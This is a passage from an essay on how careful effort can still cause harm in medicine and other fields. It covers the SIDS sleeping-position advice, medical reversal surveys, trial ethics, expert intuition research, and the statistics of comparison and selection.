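Nobody has run a randomised trial of babies' sleeping positions, so other kinds of evidence had to overturn the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which Iain Chalmers took from Benjamin Spock's manual. In *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005) reconstructed when doctors could first have known that this advice was dangerous.

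An early warning came in 1944, when a New York pathologist named Abramson noted that two-thirds of babies thought to have suffocated were lying face down, which was not the usual sleeping position at the time. Health officials began a campaign against front sleeping. The following year a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets or a rubber sheet, and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only under the rubber sheet. He also complained that talk of suffocation made parents feel guilty. The campaign soon ended. Woolley had tested only one way front sleeping might kill a baby, but doctors took his result as evidence that the position itself was safe.

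Spock recommended that babies sleep on their backs in his 1955 edition and on their fronts in 1956. He later argued that a baby on its back might choke or flatten one side of its head. Many other writers repeated his reasons, and some books still recommended front sleeping until 1988.

Meanwhile, researchers had started to compare babies who died suddenly with similar babies who lived. In a London study published in 1965, 25 per cent of the dead babies were found on their fronts, while 11 per cent of the living babies usually slept that way. These figures are not directly comparable, because a baby can roll over. A study in Northern Ireland followed in 1970. When Gilbert and colleagues combined the two studies, the odds of sudden death were 2.9 times as high for babies on their fronts as for babies on their backs, though the plausible range was wide, from 1.15 to 7.5 times.

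No one combined the studies at the time. The second study's author doubted his own result. Another researcher found that 85 per cent of victims in a large American study were on their fronts, but said the proportion was similar among other babies, without giving figures for them. Several teams collected data during the 1970s and published nothing until 1986 or later. The first review of the evidence appeared in 1988, and the books did not consistently recommend putting babies to sleep on their backs until 1995.

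The advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts also made its own harm harder to detect. Careful, better-off parents were more likely to follow it, and their babies were at lower risk for other reasons, so front sleeping looked less dangerous than it was. In studies from before the advice changed, front sleeping roughly tripled the odds of death. In later studies, when careful parents had switched to putting babies on their backs, it raised the odds almost sevenfold. Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect. They add that parents' biased reports of how their babies had slept could also explain part of the increase.

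The harm stayed hidden until 1965 because the deaths were scattered and no comparison was available. After 1970 the evidence for a comparison existed, but the people giving advice had not put it together.

Gilbert and colleagues estimate that a systematic review in 1970 might have saved the lives of more than 10,000 British babies. Their figure for Europe, the United States and Australasia is at least 50,000. They call their method crude. For England and Wales, they assumed that without the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts, the death rate from 1974 to 1991 would have been as low as in the year after the national campaign for back sleeping. This gives about 11,000 extra deaths, or nearly 12 a week. The estimate does not account for other changes that might have lowered the rate by then, and it depends on parents and doctors acting promptly on two small studies.

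The two studies gave a doctor in 1970 a reason to stop recommending front sleeping while someone ran a larger study. He could reasonably have thought the danger unproven, but he had no good evidence for the advice either. The strongest evidence came only after the advice changed, when deaths fell steeply. Spock was partly right that back sleeping could flatten babies' heads. *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Deformational Plagiocephaly and Brachycephaly in Finland* reports that cases of flattened heads increased there as back sleeping became more common.

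### Whether it is fair to withhold a treatment

Trials are slow, and while they run, half the patients may go without something that would help them. Many British doctors rejected randomisation when Bradford Hill proposed it. In the streptomycin trial, he could reply that Britain had too little of the drug to treat everyone who needed it. *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health* reports that the government could afford enough for only 55 patients, so drawing lots was a fair way to share it.

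When there is enough of the treatment for everyone, as there usually is, the ethical case for randomizing depends on *equipoise*, which *The Internet and Clinical Trials* defines as uncertainty about whether any of the treatments is better than the others. Doctors should not leave the choice to chance if they already have good evidence that one treatment is better. Without that evidence, a patient in the comparison group may be missing a benefit or avoiding a harm, as the placebo patients in CAST and CRASH did, and nobody yet knows which.

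The uncertainty that justifies a trial has to be real, but a doctor can feel certain without good reason, as many cardiologists did about encainide. His confidence alone cannot make a trial unethical, because then the treatments that most needed testing would be the hardest to test. A trial is unethical if the evidence would already persuade a well-informed colleague who doubted him. That can happen while the trial is running, so independent committees examine the results along the way and can recommend stopping early.

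CRASH took five years, but doctors had already been giving steroids for decades without finding out whether they worked. For rare harms, a trial may be impractical as well as slow. If front sleeping raised the risk of sudden death from one in a thousand babies to three in a thousand, a trial would need about 16,000 babies to have a good chance of detecting the increase, and no ethics committee would allow it now. Comparisons like those Gilbert and colleagues combined are then the best evidence anyone will get.

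Judging when uncertainty has ended can be difficult. When the CAST investigators stopped two of the drugs in 1989, patients on the third, moricizine, had not died at a significantly higher rate than those on placebo, and the investigators kept testing it. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who were not taking it, and the investigators stopped that trial too.

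## How often careful effort succeeds: surveys of trials and successes without them

Critics of evidence-based medicine, the movement that wants doctors to rely on fair comparisons, object that its famous examples of harm are exceptions. *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective* (Howick, Koletsi and colleagues, 2022) describes the dispute. The critics point to penicillin and to the great increase in lifespans over the last century, and other scholars reply that people live longer mainly because of better hygiene and greater wealth. More examples can't settle the dispute, so several groups of researchers have instead counted how often treatments pass or fail when tested.

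### Established practices put to the test

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 1,344 articles about a medical practice, 363 tested something doctors already did. The review counted a *medical reversal* when an established practice proved no better than a lesser one, such as an older treatment or none at all. It found 146 reversals and 138 reaffirmations, in which the established practice did better. The other 79 studies were inconclusive.

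*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) extended the count to later years and two more leading journals, *JAMA* and the *Lancet*. It included only randomised trials, and two reviewers independently classified each one. When a trial seemed to reverse a practice, the team looked for a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, and dropped the 19 apparent reversals that a review contradicted. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* applies a similar method to cancer journals.

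| Survey | Journals and years | Studies of established practices | Reversals | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | One general journal, 2001–10 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Three general journals, 2003–17 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | Cancer journals, 2009–18 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

The rate dropped from 40 to 24 per cent because the second survey classed a larger share of its trials as tests of established practices, so the drop does not mean that doctors had become better at choosing treatments. Herrera-Perez and colleagues put 54 per cent of their trials in that category, compared with 27 per cent in the earlier survey. They counted a practice as established if a guideline recommended it or if they could show that anyone used it outside a trial, even if few doctors did. Reversals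 made up about the same share of all the studies of medical practice, new and old, in both surveys (11 per cent in the first and 13 per cent in the second).

Some reversals are also weaker findings than the word suggests, because a trial could count as one just by failing to show a benefit. One British trial offered women yearly mammograms from about the age of 40. Deaths from breast cancer were 17 per cent lower in that group than among other women, but the plausible range ran from 34 per cent lower to 4 per cent higher. The trial did not rule out a substantial benefit, yet it is on the list of reversals. The list also includes a trial of a sleeping pill in which 16 people took the drug and 12 took a placebo.

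Other reversals are more convincing. Ambulance crews had begun using a machine to compress the chests of people whose hearts had stopped. In a trial with 767 patients, 3.1 per cent of those treated with the machine left hospital with good brain function, compared with 7.5 per cent of those given compressions by hand. Compression stockings, which guidelines recommended after a stroke, did not reduce blood clots in the legs and caused more adverse events. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals. The other 187 had either an inconclusive review or none.

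### Why the share reversed is not the share wrong

The first survey covered only practices that someone had chosen to test, in studies that a leading journal had chosen to publish, and both choices affect the result. Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013) nevertheless reported the survey as showing that about 40 per cent of current medical practices may be ineffective.

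Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 100 are useless. Their colleagues have begun to doubt many of the useless ones, so researchers test 40 of those and only 60 of the 900 sound ones. If every trial gets the right answer, 40 per cent of the tested practices will fail, although only 10 per cent of all practices are useless. More generally, if researchers are r times as likely to test a useless practice as a sound one, and a share s of the tested practices fail, then the share of useless practices overall is

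s / (s + r(1 − s))

When s is 0.4, this comes to 40 per cent if r is 1, 25 per cent if r is 2, and 10 per cent if r is 6, as in the example.

Nobody has measured r, the likelihood that a useless practice is tested relative to that of a sound one. It is probably greater than 1, because an ethical trial requires real uncertainty, and few researchers will spend years testing a practice that everyone has good reason to trust. But some bad practices escape testing because doctors trust them without good reason. Companies also have little to gain from testing a product that already sells well. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found that industry was the sole funder of 9 per cent of the trials that reversed a practice, while it funded 35 to 49 per cent of the trials on a large public register. The gap may also arise because companies' trials less often reach unwelcome results. If useless practices were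 only half as likely to be tested as sound ones, a 40 per cent failure rate would mean that 57 per cent of all practices were useless.

Journal editors add another bias of uncertain size. A trial that overturns a common treatment is news, so a leading journal may prefer it to one that confirms what doctors already believed. The surveys show that reversals are common among the studies these journals publish, but they cannot establish a rate for medicine as a whole.

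### How much good evidence exists

Many practices have never been properly tested. According to *The reversal of cardiology practices*, only 11 per cent of the recommendations in the main American heart guidelines rest on the highest grade of evidence, and 48 per cent rest on the lowest.

Howick and colleagues looked for good evidence across the whole of medicine by taking a random sample of 35 per cent of the systematic reviews of health care that the organisation Cochrane published between 2008 and early 2021. From these they extracted 1,567 treatments and programmes that researchers had compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care. The reviewers had used a standard scale called GRADE to rate the evidence for each one from very low to high quality.

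Only 87 of the 1,567 treatments, or 5.6 per cent, passed all three of the team's tests: high-quality evidence on the main outcome, a statistically significant benefit, and a judgement by the reviewers that the treatment was effective. The other 94 per cent may include treatments that work, because 1,409 treatments lacked high-quality evidence on their main outcome. Of the 158 that had it, 106 showed a statistically significant benefit, so about two-thirds of the treatments with good evidence seemed to work.

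That two-thirds may be too generous, since a treatment that already looks promising is more likely to get the large trials that earn a high grade. The 5.6 per cent may understate medicine's success, since, as Howick and colleagues note, doctors have little need to review a treatment whose effect is dramatic. The success rate also depends heavily on the criterion. *Cochrane systematic reviews as a source of information for practice and trials* reports that reviewers judged at least one treatment effective in 48.5 per cent of 852 reviews from a single year. In 16.3 per cent, they advised against a treatment or could not recommend it.

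There was even less evidence about harm. Researchers had measured harms for only 577 of the 1,567 treatments, and they found a statistically significant harm for 127 of these. Such a harm may be a side effect that patients gladly accept in return for a cure, so these 127 treatments did not necessarily do more harm than good. For nearly two-thirds of the treatments, a doctor weighing benefit against harm would have found no figures for harm in the review.

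### New treatments against old ones

In 1997 Iain Chalmers, who had once repeated Spock's advice about sleeping babies, asked how likely a new treatment is to beat the established one. He joined a group that studied complete series of trials, which public funders had registered at or before the start, to avoid the bias against publishing disappointing results. Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials*, found four such series, with 743 trials and 297,744 patients. Most of the trials concerned cancer.

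New treatments did better than the ones they were meant to replace slightly more than half the time, but few were much better. On average, they reduced the risk of the trial's main outcome by about 9 per cent and the risk of death by about 5 per cent. The success rate stayed about the same for fifty years, although biologists learned a great deal about disease during that period.

This record is humbling for the researchers, who had usually spent years developing a treatment and hoped it would win. But Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that the ethics of trials would produce a nearly even split no matter how skilled the researchers were. If researchers were 80 per cent confident that the new treatment was better, most patients and doctors would refuse to let chance decide who received it. The trials that take place are therefore those whose results experts cannot predict. New treatments are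 also tested against the best results of earlier careful work, so a field can improve steadily even if only about half of its new ideas succeed.

If doctors had adopted every new treatment in these trials without testing it, nearly half of the changes would have been for the worse, and patients would have gained only the small average benefit. With the trial results, doctors can keep the better treatments and drop the others.

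The complete series also suggest how much published articles overstate the success rate of new practices. In the *New England Journal* survey, 77 per cent of the articles on new practices favoured the new one. Funding probably explains some of the difference. An earlier analysis of published trials, which Djulbegovic and colleagues cite, found that new treatments were favoured in 56 per cent of trials funded by governments or charities and 74 per cent of those funded by companies. Companies may choose more promising treatments to test, or they may compare them with weak alternatives. Djulbegovic and colleagues could not study this because they had no complete series of company trials. Their sample is also less than 1 per cent of all randomised trials.

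### Treatments that needed no trial

These surveys leave out some of medicine's greatest successes because nobody needed a randomised trial to recognise them. Before 1922, children with the severe form of diabetes wasted away and died, usually within a year or two. When doctors in Toronto began injecting them with insulin, children close to death regained weight and went home. The doctors could tell that insulin worked because they already knew how such children fared without it.

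Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, propose a rule for such cases. They treat the effect of a treatment as a signal and the ordinary course of the disease as background noise. If the condition is stable or steadily worsening, even a single sudden improvement stands out. The rule compares the rate of improvement with treatment to the rate without it, and it has two requirements:

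- The treated group must improve, or do worse, at a rate more than ten times that of the untreated group.
- Chance alone must have less than a one in a hundred probability of producing the difference.

One of their examples is a child with a bead stuck in one nostril. The child's mother blocks the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes out within ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put through 720 earlier periods of ten seconds. To avoid dividing by zero, Glasziou and colleagues count the absence of any earlier success as half a success, which gives a ratio of

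1 ÷ (0.5 / 720) = 1,440

Parents are more likely to tell others about this trick if it works, so one success is not enough evidence. But it worked for 15 children in a series of 19, and Glasziou and colleagues think doctors can recommend it without a randomised trial. The effect can also be slower. If a birthmark has not changed for ten years and fades within three months of laser treatment, the ratio is 80. Glasziou and colleagues also list ether for surgery, blood transfusion for severe shock and stitches for large wounds among treatments with dramatic effects.

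The threshold is ten because simulations suggest that hidden differences between treated and untreated patients would have to be implausibly strong to produce a ratio above five or ten, though any threshold is a matter of judgement. Smaller ratios have misled doctors badly. Studies without randomisation suggested that hormone treatment after the menopause and beta carotene supplements prevented disease, but the ratios were only about two, and randomised trials contradicted these findings.

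Most of the harms in earlier sections were of this smaller size. The ratio of deaths was between two and three in CAST, about 1.5 in the hospital figures for bloodletting, and about 1.2 in CRASH. Only Lesassier Hamilton's disputed report, with a ratio of nearly twelve, would pass the threshold.

A treatment can also have a dramatic benefit and a hidden harm, as oxygen did for premature babies. The rule could have confirmed the benefit, but doctors could not have used it to detect the harm or to work out how much oxygen was best.

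### A rocket that worked the first time

Engineers sometimes succeed at the first full attempt. On 9 November 1967 NASA launched its Moon rocket, the Saturn V, for the first time, without a crew. The cautious way to test a three-stage rocket was to fly the first stage with dummy stages on top, then add one working stage at a time. George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programme, had decided in 1963 to fly everything together. The first and second stages had never flown before, but all three stages worked, and the third restarted in orbit as planned.

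The engineers had already learned much from testing the parts. The third stage had flown on a smaller rocket the year before, using the same type of engine that powered the second stage. The engineers had also clamped each stage to a test stand and fired it at full power. The first-stage engines had given the most trouble, because early versions developed violent pressure waves that could destroy them within a fraction of a second. No theory could reliably predict which designs would be stable. Over about 2,000 full-scale firings, engineers changed the plate that sprayed fuel into the engine and set off small bombs inside the running engine to disturb the combustion, until they had a design in which the disturbance quickly died away.

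For other parts of the problem, they had a theory that people had tested for centuries. Newton's laws imply that, without gravity or air resistance, a stage increases a rocket's speed by

v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

where v is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass when the stage ignites, m₁ is its mass when the fuel runs out and ln is the natural logarithm. Engineers could measure the exhaust and the masses on the ground, calculate the losses to gravity and air, and predict a flight that nobody had yet made.

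The second Saturn V flight, in April 1968, went much worse. The rocket shook lengthwise, two engines in the second stage shut down early, and the third stage would not restart. Engineers traced one shutdown and the failed restart to a thin fuel line that had broken from vibration. In ground tests, air had condensed around the very cold line and damped the vibration, which hid a fault that appeared in the vacuum of space. The other shutdown happened because crossed wires sent the failed engine's shutdown command to a healthy one. Engineers reproduced the break in a vacuum chamber and corrected the faults. In December, the third Saturn V carried three astronauts around the Moon.

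Like the disasters in earlier sections, the Saturn V is a single case chosen for its outcome, and other careful teams have failed at the same stage. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself less than 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its designers had reused guidance software from the reliable Ariane 4 without testing it on the new rocket's faster flight path. The Saturn V still shows that a first full attempt can succeed when engineers have tested the parts under realistic conditions and can use sound theory to predict how they will work together. Its engineers also got clear feedback, because engine failures were obvious.

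### What the rates mean for the claim

The weak claim that care raises the chance of a good result fits this evidence well. New treatments were slightly better on average than established ones, and about two-thirds of the treatments with high-quality evidence showed a benefit. But the surveys cannot measure how much of this success came from care, because nobody runs trials of treatments picked at random.

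The evidence counts more heavily against the strong claim. The two surveys of general journals together list 542 reversals, in nearly every branch of medicine. Even if many of those findings are weak, there are too many reversals to dismiss as a few notorious exceptions. Doctors had adopted these practices believing they helped, and official guidelines sometimes supported them.

However, the surveys are better evidence that care does not reliably help patients than that it does not reliably protect them from harm. Their totals combine treatments that injured people, as the chest-compression machine seems to have done, with treatments that did no good, so nobody can work out from them how often sincere and careful doctors left their patients worse off. A useless treatment can still have side effects or take the place of something better, but it is a lesser failure than a treatment that kills.

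## Studies of judgement: when experience makes experts better

Doctors with decades of experience used many of the treatments that later failed in trials. Yet most patients would choose a surgeon who has done an operation a thousand times over one on his first day, and they would usually be right. Psychologists have tried to work out why experience makes people better at some kinds of work and only more confident at others.

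### Two psychologists who expected to disagree

Gary Klein spent much of his career studying experts whose intuitions were good. In the 1980s he and his colleagues asked fire commanders how they made decisions at fires. He expected them to compare two options, but they usually thought of only one, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. Other researchers in this tradition studied nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. The researchers went through particular cases with them and found a set of signs, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature.

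Daniel Kahneman had the opposite experience as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he had come to know each candidate and could predict how well the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the *illusion of validity*. The failure made sense to him partly because he had read a 1954 book by Paul Meehl, who reviewed about 20 studies and found that simple statistical formulas almost always predicted people's behaviour better than clinicians did.

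Kahneman and Klein spent several years on a joint article about their differences and found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, published in 2009, traces much of the apparent conflict to the professions each side studied and the standards it used. Klein's colleagues compared experts with the best people in the same profession, while Kahneman's compared them with the best formula using the same information. An experienced clinician can be more accurate than a beginner but less accurate than the formula.

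Both accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. A nurse recognises an infected baby much as a child recognises a dog, without being able to list the signs. This kind of skill requires two things:

1. *Regular cues.* The situation must contain signs that are reliably linked to what will happen, or to what will happen if the expert acts in a certain way.
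2. *A chance to learn them.* The expert needs long practice, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

Cues can be regular without making every outcome certain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the cards follow fixed odds, so she can learn which bets pay in the long run. Share prices offer almost no regular cues, because traders have already acted on any public information that would help predict them.

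It can be hard to tell which condition is missing. In 2005 the political scientist Philip Tetlock reported that experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at forecasting political events years ahead. Kahneman and Klein conclude that such events are too complex for anyone to forecast. But long-range forecasters also get little feedback, and get it late, so either the complexity or the poor feedback could explain the experts' failure.

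A formula can make some use of even weak cues. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 comparisons between formulas and clinicians, mostly in psychology and medicine. Formulas were more accurate in 63, clinicians in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. The formulas were often wrong too. They were more accurate largely because they applied weak cues the same way every time, whereas people often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice.

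Experts cannot tell whether an intuition is correct by how sure they feel, because correct and mistaken intuitions feel alike. People tend to be confident when their information fits together, even if there is little of it or it is unreliable. More information can make overconfidence worse. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp in which the gap between people's confidence and their accuracy grew as they read more of a case study.

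### The doctor who spread typhoid

According to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment *kind* if it provides accurate and reliable feedback and *wicked* if feedback is absent or biased. Biased feedback can be worse than none, because people who get no feedback may at least remain unsure.

Hogarth's best-known example is a doctor of the early twentieth century who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. To check, he felt the patient's tongue with his fingers, then moved on to the next patient without washing his hands. Many of the patients he suspected did develop typhoid, because he was spreading it to them with his hands.

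Hogarth told the story in a 2001 book, and took it from Lewis Thomas, an American physician and essayist. Thomas lived from 1913 to 1993, according to *The Lives of Lewis Thomas* in Issues in Science and Technology, so he probably heard about the doctor from someone older. The story is better as an illustration than as evidence that such a doctor existed.

The doctor's feedback would have seemed excellent, because his predictions were definite, he could check them within weeks, and they kept coming true. Being more conscientious would have made him do more harm, since every extra examination was another chance to infect someone. To discover his mistake, he would have had to leave some of the patients he suspected unexamined and see whether they fell ill too.

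### How an employer can hide her own mistakes

In 1978 Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people stay confident in their judgement when studies have found that it predicts little or nothing. Part of their answer was that people get misleading feedback, because acting on a judgement often keeps them from seeing evidence against it. An employer who hires the applicants she expects to do well sees how they perform, but she never learns how the applicants she rejected would have done.

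Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and 700 of them would do the work well. An employer who drew names from a hat would hire about 70 good workers. If she chose by handwriting instead, and handwriting had nothing to do with the work, she would also hire about 70. She might well take this as proof that her method works, though about 70 per cent of the people she rejected would also have done the work well.

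The next table adds two more imaginary employers, one whose method is worse than chance and one with a good method for a much harder job.

| Job and method | Hired people who do well | Rejected people who would have done well |
|---|---|---|
| Easy job, worthless method | 70 of 100 | 630 of 900 (70%) |
| Easy job, method that favours weaker applicants | 60 of 100 | 640 of 900 (71%) |
| Hard job, good method | 45 of 100 | 155 of 900 (17%) |

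Only 200 of the 1,000 applicants could do the hard job, so the good method more than doubles the success rate of random hiring. But the employer who uses it sees more failures than successes, while the employer whose method does harm sees mostly successes. Neither can judge her method without the last column, which describes people she never sees at work.

Hiring people can also help them succeed, so an employer can help make her own prediction come true, as the doctor who carried typhoid on his hands did. If the company trains its new staff well, perhaps 85 of the 100 people in the first row will do well instead of 70. The employer may credit her skill at choosing people, although those she rejected would have gained as much from the training.

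Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, points to a later paper by Hogarth and two colleagues that separates the setting in which people gather information from the setting in which they use it. The employer gathers information from the people she hired and uses it to judge everyone who applies. She could reduce this mismatch by hiring a few applicants she would normally reject and comparing them with the rest. But she expects those people to fail, so a conscientious employer will feel she has a good reason not to try.

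### Forecasters and doctors

A forecaster is well *calibrated* if events happen about 70 per cent of the time when she gives them a 70 per cent chance. Most people find this difficult. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, people were 65 to 70 per cent confident on tasks where they were right only about half the time, such as saying whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia.

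Weather forecasters predicting rain are much better calibrated than people guessing about drawings, though the two groups are not directly comparable. Forecasters' work meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. They make forecasts every day and soon find out whether it rained, whatever they predicted, and their forecasts do not affect the weather. They predict temperature and rain better than hail.

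Doctors' results are more mixed. *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 59 articles that compared doctors' age or years in practice with their knowledge or the quality of their care. Most found that more experienced doctors did worse. A later review, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021), found a very different pattern in studies published between 2004 and 2020.

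| Result with more experience | Studies up to 2004 (62 evaluations) | Studies from 2004 to 2020 (63 evaluations) |
|---|---|---|
| Better on some or all measures | 2 (3%) | 27 (43%) |
| No association | 13 (21%) | 22 (35%) |
| Worse on some or all measures | 45 (73%) | 14 (22%) |
| Better at first, then worse | 2 (3%) | not listed separately |

The strongest study of patients' survival in the earlier review covered 39,007 patients hospitalised with heart attacks and 4,546 doctors. Deaths rose by 0.5 per cent for every year since the doctor graduated, after adjusting for how ill the patients were and the doctor's specialty. The standard error was 0.27, so the true increase could be close to zero or about twice as large. The analysis also adjusted for the number of patients each doctor saw, which may have removed some of the benefit of practice.

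The studies mostly compared older doctors with younger ones at a single point in time, and the two groups had trained in different decades, so these figures do not show that doctors get worse as they practise. Choudhry and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that doctors learn a set of treatments in training and do not always update it. Many of the studies tested knowledge of current guidelines, which favours recent graduates. All 12 studies that tested knowledge found that experienced doctors knew less. Few studies tested whether experienced doctors were better at diagnosis or at handling complicated cases. Researchers may also not have reported comparisons in which experience made no difference.

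The later review found that experience most clearly improved safety, particularly in surgery. Becker's Hospital Review's *Surgeons get better with experience, study shows* reports that surgeons improve at the particular operations they perform, then level off, and in a few studies decline near the end of their careers. *Physician age and patient outcomes* found that younger surgeons' patients had more complications in some studies, but it also found some evidence that patients who received medical care from younger doctors were less likely to die. This is roughly what we would expect from Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because a surgeon can see a torn blood vessel at once, while a physician who prescribes an outdated heart drug may never learn that another drug would have saved the patient.

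### Therapists who could see their results

Comparing the same people at different points in their careers avoids the problem of different generations. *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) tracked 170 therapists at an American university's counselling centre, using data from 6,591 of their patients. The records spanned 18 years, but covered half of the therapists for about two and a half years or less. Before every session, patients filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and work, and therapists could look at the scores at any time.

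The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, a summary by three of the researchers, reports that patients improved by an average of 0.94 standard deviations, which is usually considered large. Some of that gain probably had nothing to do with therapy, since people tend to seek help when they feel at their worst, and there was no untreated group for comparison. But as therapists gained experience, their patients improved very slightly less on average. Only a minority of therapists got better.

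The centre assigned patients mainly by which therapist had a free slot, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how distressed patients were at the start, the length of treatment and the size of each therapist's caseload. It is therefore unlikely that experienced therapists did worse because they saw more difficult patients. The decline also remained after the researchers allowed for earlier experience, which might have left some therapists with little room to improve. It may still be peculiar to this centre. When Germer and colleagues repeated the analysis of Goldberg and colleagues on other data in 2022, they found largely no link between experience and results, so neither study showed therapists improving with experience.

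The therapists had feedback, but nothing obliged them to use it. At another agency, supervisors routinely went through patients' scores with therapists, and an outside consultant met staff every two weeks to discuss patients who were not getting better. Therapists also chose particular skills to practise. Their results improved slightly over the years, and not only because the agency hired better therapists. This was only one agency, and therapists were not randomly assigned to its methods, but it suggests that people may need to study their results deliberately to learn from them.

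### Skill in parts of a job

A defender of experience can reply that these studies hold it to too high a standard. An expert who never learns how her work turns out overall may still become very good at parts of it. As they gained experience, the therapists at the counselling centre did improve in one respect, with fewer of their patients leaving after only one or two sessions. A therapist can see when a patient stops coming, but she cannot tell how the patient would have felt with a different therapist.

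Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill *fractionated expertise* and think it is normal in most professions. They draw on a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who listed occupations in which experienced people perform well, such as astronomers and livestock judges, and others in which they perform poorly, such as stockbrokers and court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

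A doctor in 1820 could be an expert at opening a vein and at recognising pneumonia without knowing whether bleeding cured it. Colleagues who see that an expert is quick and accurate at the tasks they can check may assume that he is equally good at the rest, and he may assume so too. Kahneman thinks this is one source of overconfidence in finance, psychotherapy and intelligence work, where people get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and very little on long-term ones.

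Klein is more hopeful, because the experts he has studied often know their limits. Weather forecasters and engineers tend to refuse questions outside their field, and good doctors notice when a case fits no familiar pattern. But he and Kahneman find this modesty mainly in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. People who rarely find out that they were wrong have fewer chances to learn the limits of their skill.

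In a field where some results are visible and others are hidden, experience should therefore first improve the skills whose results are visible. An AI researcher, for example, may become very good at making a training run finish without errors but remain poor at predicting how the trained model will behave. Whether the visible skills are enough depends on how closely they are tied to the final goal. A surgeon who causes less bleeding will usually have fewer patients die, but the therapists who kept more patients in treatment did not help them more.

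## Formal arguments: what effort cannot supply

Goldberg and colleagues needed years of records to find that therapists at one centre had not improved with experience. Some other limits on experts follow from arithmetic alone. They apply however sincere or hard-working the expert is, but only if the assumptions behind them hold.

### Learning needs a comparison

Suppose a doctor bleeds every pneumonia patient and four in five recover. He could see this result whether bleeding is useless, harmful or helpful. If four in five would have recovered anyway, bleeding does nothing. If nine in ten would have, it kills one patient in ten. If only three in five would have, it saves one in five.

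Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the point precise:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the belief is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

A recovery has a probability of 0.8 whether bleeding helps or harms, so the fraction is 1 and the doctor's odds stay the same however many patients he bleeds. Treating more patients gives him a more exact recovery rate with bleeding, but no information about the rate without it. He can conclude only that the effect of bleeding lies somewhere between killing 20 patients in a hundred and saving 80.

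The argument does not apply if he already knows the missing rate, as the doctors who first injected insulin did.

A comparison group supplies the missing rate, though it may have to be very large. For two groups of equal size, the usual calculation is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of patients in each group and p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. The figure 7.85 combines two conventions. If the difference is real, the study should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, which statisticians call its *power*. If there is no difference, the study should have only a 5 per cent chance of reporting one.

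| Death rates to tell apart | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 25% and 35% | about 325 |
| 25% and 30% | about 1,250 |
| 17.9% and 21.1%, as in CRASH | about 2,400 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many patients. A doctor who saw a hundred patients a year and treated half of them would need 25 years to detect a rise in deaths from 25 to 30 per cent. Pierre Louis, with about 40 patients in each group, could reliably have detected a rise from 25 per cent only if it reached about 54 per cent.

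These numbers hold only if the groups differ by chance alone. Detecting a dramatic effect takes far fewer patients. Ten in each group would usually be enough to reveal a treatment that cut deaths from 90 to 10 per cent.

### Choosing by a proxy disappoints

Even a well-run randomised experiment can mislead the person who acts on it. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, point out that decision-makers often test several treatments and adopt the one that did best. This favours treatments that did well partly by luck, so the winner's measured effect is, on average, larger than its true effect.

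In the simplest model, a score is the true value plus a random error. If the errors are independent of the true values and both follow a bell curve, the expected true value behind a given score is

score × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

with the score and the true value both measured from the average. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. When true values and errors vary equally, the fraction is one half. Someone who scores 20 points above average on such a test will turn out, on average, to be 10 points above average.

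The next table applies this to an employer who hires the top-scoring applicant. Values are in standard deviations of true ability.

| Applicants | Average top score | Average true ability of the person hired | Average true ability of the best applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

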